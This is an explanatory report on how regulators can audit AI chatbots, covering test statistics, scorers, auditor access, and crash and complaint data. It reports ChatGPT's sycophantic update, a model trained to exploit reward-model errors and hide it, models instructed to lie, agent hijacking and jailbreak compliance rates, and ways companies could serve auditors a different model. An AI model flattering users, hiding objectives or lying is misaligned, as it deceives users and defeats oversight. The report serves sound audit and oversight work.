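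The update had done well on OpenAI's standard question sets, including those about behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, so a chatbot that praised a bad business plan could pass all of them.

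OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. The trial also measured approval, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault that users liked.

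Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let such concerns block a release.

A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. An authority can make the same mistake by running thousands of conversations and scoring them for the wrong thing.

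Within about five days, ChatGPT users had the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again. An investigator who tested throughout that period and combined the results would have had an average failure rate across three versions, not the rate for any one of them. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so outside testers might not have known to separate their results by day.

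### What a clean result proves

Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will direct teenagers to help if they mention suicide. Investigators run 300 separate conversations in which a teenager mentions suicide, and the chatbot directs the teenager to help every time. It could still sometimes fail, because rare failures may not appear in 300 conversations.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 conversations, that chance is about 5%. To find the 95% upper bound, investigators look for the value of p that satisfies

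(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n tests are all clean, the upper limit on the behaviour's rate at 95% confidence is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that investigators need 299 clean tests to rule out a rate of 1% at that confidence level, and 29,956 to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

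| Clean, independent conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Weekly failures at that rate, with a million such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

The 95% describes the method, not the chance that the product is safe. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, investigators would get 300 clean conversations at most about one time in 20. If one of the 300 conversations fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

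*Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that two common ways of calculating error margins give a range from zero to zero when a sample contains no failures. Investigators who use standard software without checking it could then report a failure rate of exactly 0%, which 300 conversations can't establish. The exact calculation above, part of a method called Clopper–Pearson, avoids this error.

Kaur rejects the idea that safety tests are nearly worthless. This is reasonable for common failures, because a few hundred prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But the tests are far too small to rule out rare failures. The largest of the eight public question sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a system with a perfect score could still fail on about one prompt in 700.

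The bound also applies only to the kind of conversation investigators sampled. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still be close to what real attackers write. But if all 300 invented teenagers say plainly that they want to die, the result gives no upper bound for teenagers who only hint at it.

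Drawing real messages at random would solve that problem, but the sample would contain few sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random sample of 30,000 messages would include only about 15. Investigators therefore have to search for such conversations or write them. OpenAI also chooses difficult examples for its tests, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use.

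### Counting answers from the same conversation

Counting answers instead of conversations can make the upper bound too low, because the rule of three assumes independent observations and answers within a conversation may be related. Investigators might still count answers to avoid the expense of running 30,000 conversations. If each of the 300 conversations contains 20 answers, they would have 6,000 answers and an apparent upper bound of 0.05%.

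That is too optimistic, because answers in one conversation tend to succeed or fail together. A chatbot that has taken a teenager's despair for a joke will probably make the same mistake in its next answer. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if all the answers in a conversation succeed or fail together. With 20 answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 6,000 answers then count as roughly 900 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 0.33%, more than six times as high as it first seemed.

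The figure of 900 is an approximation. Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated data with grouped questions, and only a model of this kind gave reliable error ranges at every sample size. The software described in *evalci* (2026) offers another method, which repeatedly redraws whole conversations from the sample instead of single answers. This method needs some failures in the sample, though, for the reason given above.

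Investigators also can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every answer has the same score. They have to estimate it from a pilot test that produced some failures, or assume a high value to be safe. At the highest possible value, 1, the 6,000 answers count as only 300.

The same problem arises when testers repeat a question. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got 1,200 answers from 60 questions in its API test, but the answers to each question were so consistent that, by this formula, the 1,200 count as fewer than 80 independent answers.

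Investigators also have to count the same unit that the company's promise covers. If a company promised to help each teenager who mentions suicide, the unit is the conversation, and a conversation counts as a failure if the chatbot gives 19 good answers but doesn't offer help when the teenager mentions suicide. Kaur gives an example of how units can be confused. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were judged worse, so readers can calculate the share of prompts with a problem but not the share of responses.

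### Designing the sample

Investigators should divide the conversations into groups (strata) so that a good result for most users can't hide a bad one for a few. For the suicide promise, they might use three kinds of account: ages 13 to 15, ages 16 and 17, and accounts registered to adults but clearly used by a child. They might test each in two languages, with and without several weeks of remembered conversations, and with the signs of distress in one message or spread over many, which makes 24 groups.

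If investigators divided 300 conversations among the 24 groups, each group would get 12 or 13, and a group with no failures could still have a true failure rate of over 20%. To get an upper bound of 1% for every group, they need 300 conversations without a failure in each, or 7,200 in all. Even with that many conversations, if the true rate were 1% in all 24 groups, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one group showed no failures by chance. A company could then advertise that group's result as proof of safety, so the authority should decide beforehand which groups will get a separate finding.

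An overall failure rate has to reflect the size of each group. Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations with a group that accounts for 95% of use, and in 4% with the remaining group. The overall rate is about 0.3%, while a simple average of the two would be about 2%. Investigators can usually get the size of each group only from the company. They should also publish the separate rates, because parents could learn little from the 0.3% figure about the group with the 4% rate.

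Each group should include long conversations in which the user's replies are planned in advance. Peart and colleagues used the same user messages for every model, so differences between models could not come from what the user wrote. However, their user never responded to what the chatbot said, so if it asked how she was feeling, she went on to the next task.

Real people can make the messages more natural. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a study of 1,298 adults in the UK, some of whom used a chatbot to decide what to do about a medical scenario. An authority could recruit a smaller group to write messages for its invented teenagers. Varied, informal messages might also make the test harder for a model to detect.

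Running the same script several times shows whether a failure recurs. For one of Larsen's models, a single answer matched the verdict from many answers only 92.5% of the time. But because answers to the same script are correlated, new scripts usually add more information about the failure rate than further repeats do. With money for 3,000 conversations, investigators would normally learn more from running 1,000 scripts three times each than from running 30 scripts 100 times each.

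The product should stay the same during the test. The authority can ask the company to keep a fixed copy of the whole system, including its instructions, filters and memory settings. It then needs to run some of the same conversations on the public product to check that the copy behaves the same way. If it can't get a fixed copy, it should mix tests of the different groups throughout the testing period. Otherwise, if investigators test English in the first week and Spanish in the second, an update between them could look like a difference between languages.

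After an update, the old results no longer give an upper bound for the current product. Repeating 7,200 conversations every time would be impractical, but a small test can detect a serious deterioration. If the failure rate jumps to 10%, a test of 30 conversations has about a 96% chance of catching at least one failure. Small changes are much harder to detect. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per version. An authority could run a short test after each update and repeat the full test at fixed intervals, or sooner if the short test finds a problem.

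### Checking the automatic scorers

Reading 30,000 long conversations is impractical, so investigators will need a language model to score most of them. Researchers already do this, and in recent studies the model's scores mostly agree with those people give.

| Study | Human check of the automatic scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peart and colleagues | One researcher scored 80 replies | Very close agreement on a five-step scale (0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) |
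| Nepal and colleagues | One team member scored 100 replies on ten features | Agreed on 90.9% of judgments |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Three of the researchers scored 299 answers | The scorer matched the majority on 92% |

Agreement of about 90% may be good enough for comparing chatbots that fail often, but it is inadequate for measuring rare failures. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of good conversations and the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 conversations will contain about three real failures and produce about 300 false alarms. People can read the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms. OpenAI faces the same problem when it looks for rare conversations in ChatGPT, and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where most positive results may come from healthy people.

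Missed failures are a bigger problem, because nobody reads the conversations that the scorer passes. If the scorer catches only 70% of failures and flags none in 30,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 7,000, rather than the one in 10,000 it would be if the scorer caught every failure. To estimate how many failures the scorer misses, investigators can mix in conversations that people have already judged to be failures. They should also have people read a random sample of the conversations it passed.

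The choice of scorer affects the result. When Larsen rescored the same model's answers with a different scoring model, the share of requests with changing verdicts fell from 32% to 27.3%. A scorer may also favour models from its own company. Peart and colleagues used a Claude model as the scorer, and the two Claude models they tested got the best results. The scorer agreed closely with a human, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but that check covered only 80 replies across six models. An authority should use a scorer from a company it isn't investigating.

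Human raters are an imperfect standard too. OpenAI found that clinicians who rated its models' responses on mental health agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), when at least two annotators found a risk in a conversation, they agreed on the message where it began in 61.3% of cases. Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and conclude that automatic scoring still needs human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

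A narrow question makes scoring more reliable. Nepal and colleagues used two scoring models to decide whether a reply recommended outside help, and the models agreed on 98.6% of replies. Peart and colleagues had their scorer answer four yes-or-no questions and quote the words that justified each yes, which lets a person check a verdict quickly. However, narrow questions can miss poor replies. A chatbot that coldly repeats a hotline number would pass a test of whether it mentions help, so investigators may need clinicians to judge the quality of a smaller sample.

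### Which uses count and what failure rate is acceptable

The promise to point teenagers to help could mean that the chatbot mentions help once, or that it keeps trying after the user refuses. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, nearly every chatbot would pass under the first meaning. Under the second, eight of the 17 would fail at least half the time, because they stopped recommending outside help as soon as the user refused it. Testing more conversations would measure both rates more precisely, but it would not show which behaviour the company had promised. The researchers say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

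The authority must also decide which conversations count as mentioning suicide. If it includes homework questions about *Romeo and Juliet*, it can lower the failure rate without making any teenager safer, because few of those students need help. If it includes only explicit threats, it leaves out teenagers who hint. For a deception case, it should choose the uses a reasonable parent would think the promise covered, and write them down before testing starts.

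Someone then has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Kaur shows how the answer changes the amount of evidence needed. Suppose that, before testing, a regulator thinks a failure rate of 1% is as likely as one of 0.5%, and considers releasing the worse product 100 times as bad as delaying the better one. It would need 915 tests without a failure before approving the product. For rates of one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, it would need 92,097. The regulator has to choose the figure of 100 before the number of tests can be calculated.

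In an unfairness case, the authority would also have to judge whether preventing those 100 failures a week would do more good than harm. A chatbot that recommended a hotline after every sad remark would miss fewer teenagers in danger, but it might also drive away some who wanted to talk. So two officials could agree on the measured rate and still disagree about whether the company broke the law.

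## What auditors can find with more access to the model

Investigators can learn more about the situations they thought to test by running more conversations, but they may still miss behaviour that appears only in other situations, or changes a company made so that the model would look better to auditors. Auditors therefore ask to look inside the model, which developers are reluctant to allow.

### The dispute over access

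Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send inputs and read outputs, which was usually all that outside auditors of the leading models could do at the time. With the weights, the researchers wrote, auditors can calculate which small changes of wording push a model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can examine its activations for signs of something its answers don't reveal. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned not to show it. Other material from the company, such as training data and its own tests, helps auditors decide where to look. The researchers also wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean result is weaker evidence if the auditors could only send inputs and read outputs.

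Companies object that deep access exposes trade secrets, personal data and the model itself. Someone who copies the weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards. Training data and logs may contain private information about people who never agreed to an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that even ordinary API access carries some of these risks. Researchers have used it to work out features of a model, recover text from its training data and train cheaper imitations on its answers. Companies can fairly say that deeper access would add to a risk they already struggle to control.

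Casper and colleagues replied that auditors don't need their own copy of the weights. The company can keep the model on its servers and let auditors run analyses remotely, or have them work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. This answers much of the security objection, but it makes auditors depend on the company they are auditing. For example, when METR worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, it could not query the main model involved.

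Some authorities can compel access to a model, but they still have to decide what to ask for. The dispute over access has mostly been about principle, and little research has measured how much a given amount of access improves an audit.

### How much access three audit tasks need

Goyal and colleagues measured this with simulated auditors, small programs trained to do one audit task with whatever information the researchers allowed. They varied how far into the model each auditor could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was, counting size as computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

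A model processes an input in layers, each passing a set of numbers to the next. The researchers opened these hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output.

| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the company report the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
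| Models audited | 1,650 small yes-or-no programs | 1,500 small yes-or-no programs | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Least access | The yes or no | The yes or no | The text of the reply |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each program | From 100 to 3,000 conversations with each model |
| Size of the auditor's program, in adjustable numbers | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
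| Measure | Average error | Detection score | Detection score |

The detection score is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen altered answer, or a randomly chosen lie, as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. An auditor who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

#### A fairness gap

The fairness gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. If a lender's program approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The researchers trained their 1,650 programs on invented data, pushing some towards larger gaps and others towards smaller ones. The simulated auditors practised on 1,155 of the programs, and the researchers then tested them on 253 others.

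Extra queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the auditor's program was large enough to use them. Increasing the program's size reduced the error by 2 to 10 points. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

The number of queries matters so much here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. An auditor can estimate it from those answers alone, but needs enough of them. Suppose a program approves about half of each group, and an auditor simply counts its decisions. With two people from each group, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 50 percentage points. With 50 from each group it is about 10 points, and with 5,000 about one.

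An authority checking a hiring program for this kind of bias would therefore probably learn more from unlimited free queries than from the weights. A company worried about its secrets should also prefer to offer the queries.

#### Altered answers

In the second task, a dishonest company answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. Suppose an auditor submits the details of applicant A, whom a lender's program would reject. The company sends back the result for applicant B, whom the program would accept. The researchers made these swaps hard to spot by choosing the most similar case that had the opposite result and about the same confidence.

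Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, closest to the input, another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. With full access, auditors averaged roughly 0.69, which is better than guessing but far from reliable, though this average includes auditors who had only one query per model. Additional queries beyond about 100 per model made little difference.

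Access to the hidden layers matters here because the word "accepted" could refer to any applicant. The numbers in the first hidden layer are calculated directly from the applicant's details, so applicant B's numbers will not match applicant A's income and age.

A careless company would be easier to catch. When the researchers chose substitutes only for their similarity, the model's confidence in them tended to be low, and the auditor could detect nearly every swap from the raw score alone. A more determined company could fake the hidden numbers too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than faking a single answer, but they did not test it.

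#### Lies by language models

For the third task, the researchers used an existing collection of conversations in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true, such as whether Bishkek is a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

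These are the average scores for the four models with the largest auditor program:

| What the auditor could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The reply and the probabilities the model gave its words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one of the model's hidden layers and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no access to hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a program 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Access probably helps because a false statement reads the same whether the model is lying or mistaken, while the model's activations may also reflect what it has computed about the truth.

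The benefit of full access depended on the model. A small auditor program using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral with 3,000 conversations. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. An authority that set its access standard after testing only Gemma might require too little access from other companies.

#### Unfamiliar kinds of lies

The researchers then tested the same auditors, without retraining, on three kinds of lies that were new to them. The average score of auditors with full access and 3,000 conversations fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

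More access sometimes made auditors worse at detecting lies. One set of conversations uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. The user states a harmful purpose, and the model lies by choosing a different answer from the one it gives when nobody mentions harm. Auditors who saw the replies and word probabilities scored 0.57 on Llama's lies and 0.56 on Mistral's. With every available layer, they scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. The score for Qwen hardly changed. More access did help auditors detect lies in which a model misdescribes its own character, raising the score for Llama from 0.73 to 0.81.

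The auditors had probably learned the signs of one kind of lie. When a model is instructed to deceive, its activations may contain traces of those instructions. An auditor who can see the activations may learn to recognise the traces instead of the lie itself, and will then miss a model that lies for some other reason. More practice on the first kind of lie can reinforce this mistake. The results for Llama fit this explanation, because its auditors did best on lies about the model's character, and some of those conversations also contain instructions to lie.

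A consumer authority would usually be looking for unfamiliar lies, because it wouldn't know in advance how a product might deceive people. It would also have to decide which lies matter. In another set of conversations, the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a question about weapons, and its developer may well want it to do so. If a lie detector flagged this reply, that would not show that the company deceived its customers.

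#### The limits of the study

Two of the three tasks involved tiny programs with five inputs and invented data. The simulated auditors couldn't change their questions in response to what they found, as a human team would. They had also practised on examples with known answers, and a real authority is unlikely to have 1,155 similar models with known fairness gaps. The language models were large enough to be useful products, but the researchers tested them on only one task. The auditors had access to activations but not to training data, logs or internal documents.

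So an auditor of ChatGPT cannot tell from the scores how many queries or layers they would need. The contrast between the tasks is more useful because it shows that, for some questions, a company can offer more queries instead of disclosing its secrets. An authority should therefore decide what it wants to find out before it argues about access.

### A search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic tested whether human auditors could discover a problem in a model without knowing what it was. Developers often train a language model with automated scorers, known as reward models, that rate its answers. The researchers invented a list of errors that such scorers supposedly make, and trained a model to exploit them. One supposed error was giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate, so the model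 added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included analysing activations, searching the training data and provoking the model into odd behaviour.

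The result supports Casper and colleagues, because the model's answers contained clues that the fourth team couldn't piece together in the time available. It doesn't show that the weights made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the invented errors. A consumer authority might get similar clues by demanding training documents, without access to the weights. Four teams are also too few to show how often black-box auditors would fail. The researchers had planted a flaw for them to find, whereas an ordinary product may have no single hidden objective that explains its faults.

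Auditors can also misuse internal evidence. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write 600 reports on passages from AI laws and policies, changing only the supporting evidence for each passage. Some reports drew on extracts and notes about the passage, some on readings of another model's activations, and some on both. With the activation readings, the reports cited about 10 items on average instead of four, but human reviewers gave them 3.25 out of 5 for grounding their claims in the passage, compared with 4.52 for reports based on extracts and notes. Reports with both kinds of evidence were about as well grounded as those with extracts and notes, and slightly more useful.

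Yoo also supplied internal evidence from the wrong case. Of the 60 reports, 39 scored highly for correctness even though they seriously misused the evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that it was weak. A language model wrote the reports, and the answers were already in the passages, so the study provides little evidence about experts looking for hidden behaviour. But it does show that a report can present technical evidence as support for a conclusion that rests on something else. Before an authority relies on a reading of a model's activations, it should check whether the same method gives a different result on a case where it ought to.

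### Checking that auditors tested the customers' model

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test, ran the full pollution controls during it and relaxed them on the road. Researchers noticed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary driving, and US regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that a company could build the same deception into an AI system.

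An AI company could cheat a test more easily than Volkswagen did, because its product usually runs on its own servers. It could recognise an auditor by the account, payment card or network address, then send the auditor's questions to a better model or add an instruction to be careful. It also has a financial motive, since giving everyone else a weaker model usually costs less. Auditors can also get different answers from other users without any dishonesty, because companies try out updates on some users first and an auditor's account may or may not be among them.

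The simplest check is to test the product in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. Staff can open accounts that the company cannot connect with the authority, send the same questions as the official auditors, and compare the two sets of answers. Because a chatbot's wording varies even when a question is repeated, staff need many answers to each question and a statistical test of whether the two sets differ.

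Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin applied such a test to 31 API endpoints in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Each endpoint offered one of Meta's Llama models through one provider, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those produced with Meta's published weights. The differences do not prove that any provider cheated, since a provider might have compressed the model to save money or used different settings. Still, a safety test of Meta's weights would not have described exactly what customers of those 11 endpoints received.

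Auditors can also take a digital fingerprint of the files, which is a short code that a standard calculation produces from the weights, instructions and filter settings. Changing any file changes the code, so if auditors repeat the calculation months later and get the same code, the files have not changed. The company does not have to reveal what the files contain. However, a matching code doesn't prove that the company uses those files to answer its customers.

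A zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove a statement to another without revealing anything else, can establish that a particular answer came from the approved model. The company first commits to the approved model, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. When it later supplies an answer, it also supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model produced that answer from the question asked. The auditor can check this proof without seeing the weights.

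Producing these proofs takes a great deal of computing. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their system on programs that process tables of data and on MobileNet-v2, an image model, both far smaller than a modern chatbot. They describe other researchers' methods that need less computing because they prove only a random sample of answers. If a company used an unapproved model for 1% of its answers, checking 300 answers at random would catch at least one of those answers about 95% of the time. This works only if the company must commit to every answer before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

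Even a perfect proof covers only what the company committed to. If the commitment leaves out hidden instructions or filters, the company can change them and still pass. The proof also cannot show that the approved model is safe. For now, an authority would probably do better with accounts it opens without telling the company, and with records of how the company routes requests to its models. Those records might also show why two users got different answers.

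### US government tests of models anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, auditors can download the model, examine its activations and train it further without having to negotiate access.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three such models from DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluators used 19 sets of tests, some public and some they had built with universities and other federal agencies. The main findings come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

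| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacked agents | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task |
| Requests for harmful help | With a common trick for getting past safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests; the US models complied with 8% |
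| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the security results are not simply due to an unlucky choice of model. The comparison of 94% with 8% is the most informative because it gives both rates. "12 times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its customers' email would need to know which. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

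Critics objected to the politics of the evaluation. In the announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called DeepSeek "adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report a political attack and said it contained no evidence of a backdoor or spyware. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page for the centre under its new name, lists helping to ensure US dominance of international standards as part of the centre's mission, which adds to the suspicion.

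The politics do not make the 94% wrong, and other researchers can download the same model and try to repeat the result. Results that depend on private tests will be harder to check. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through online services, where a company can add protections around the model, while a downloaded model has only the protections its developer trained into it. Those added protections may explain part of the gap in compliance. The gap is real for a buyer choosing between the online and downloaded models, whatever its cause, but it may be weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model.

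NIST reports results for named models, not for DeepSeek's consumer app. The app has its own instructions and filters, and in early 2025 users saw it begin answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and then erase them. An auditor who tested only the weights would not see this. The app also sends conversations to DeepSeek's servers. People who run the model on their own computers avoid this, but they lose any protection the app's filters provide and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

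The evaluation is therefore good evidence about products that other companies build on DeepSeek's weights without adding safeguards, but weaker evidence about the app. It would not have helped the Italian authority AGCM decide whether DeepSeek's users saw a clear warning about false answers.

In April 2026 the centre evaluated a newer Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The centre has since turned to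 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, according to NIST's list of the centre's releases.

NIST (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking and attempts to get past its safeguards better than the other Chinese open-weight models the centre has tested, but adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

Consumer authorities may not get further evidence from the centre. Its mandate concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and does not cover advertising claims or teenagers. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By 8 November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according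 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). However, it is taking comments on a draft guide to evaluation until February 2027.

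## Logs, complaints and crash data from real use

Even with full access to a model, auditors can't tell how often customers run into its faults. Complaints, usage logs and accident reports can help, and they also contain situations that no tester thought to try.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has used logs, complaints and crash data for years, and its investigations of Tesla are the most developed official example. Tesla sells two driver assistance systems. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Both require a driver who watches the road, can take over and remains responsible for the car.

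### Why a count needs a denominator

A 2021 NHTSA order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a driver assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla filed 135 of these reports for March 2026 and 236 for July, including four about fatal crashes.

The count rose by 75% in four months. The systems may have become more dangerous, or Tesla's customers may have driven 75% more miles with them on. The reports don't show which, because the order doesn't require manufacturers to give the miles driven. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in a June 2026 letter to require mileage data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). According to the letter, the agency regards the reports as an early warning of defects and not as a way to compare companies.

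Comparing two rates can also mislead if they count different things. Tesla executives have called a car using FSD ten times safer than one with a human driver. A Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026) found that Tesla counted only airbag-triggering crashes for its own cars, but compared them with a federal rate that includes much milder crashes. Ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted called the statistics misleading marketing. When both rates count only airbag crashes, Tesla's advantage falls from tenfold to threefold, according to heise online's *Tesla FSD*. Some of the remaining gap may come from the better safety features of newer cars, since Tesla's cars are 4.1 years old on average and the typical American car is 12.8 years old.

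The safety benefit in Tesla's own studies also depends heavily on the comparison group. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its safety evidence, reports that cars using FSD have 71–90% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas without active safety features, but only 40–69% fewer than those with such features. The second comparison is fairer, but it could still overstate FSD's safety benefit if drivers tend to switch the system off in snow or heavy traffic.

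### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit police cars or other vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. It demanded data from Tesla and 12 other manufacturers to compare their systems.

By the end of August 2023, staff had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. For 446 of them they used video from the cars' cameras, data recorders and logs. For the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

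| What staff found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
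| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

Only the first three groups, 467 of the 956 crashes, counted towards the findings about Autopilot. Attributing all 956 to the system would have roughly doubled the count. More than half of the fatal crashes fell outside the three groups. Complaints about a chatbot need the same sorting, since some will concern another product or leave out most of the conversation.

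Staff also used the vehicle data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These data had large gaps. Tesla's cars usually don't alert the company to a crash unless an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags fire in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. The alert also fails if the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks the antenna. Staff found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed.

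Tesla may report more crashes partly because it hears about more of them, whereas most other manufacturers wait for customers to file a claim. NHTSA therefore looked at what had happened in each crash instead of comparing the companies by report counts alone. A consumer authority would face the same problem with chatbots, because a company that searches its conversations for signs of danger will record more failures than one that doesn't.

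### Inattention as part of the safety question

NHTSA reasons in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) that misuse by a driver does not rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable. For example, if a driver ignores a parked fire engine for eight seconds and hits it, Tesla could argue that the driver is to blame because it tells drivers to pay attention, but Autopilot could still be defective.

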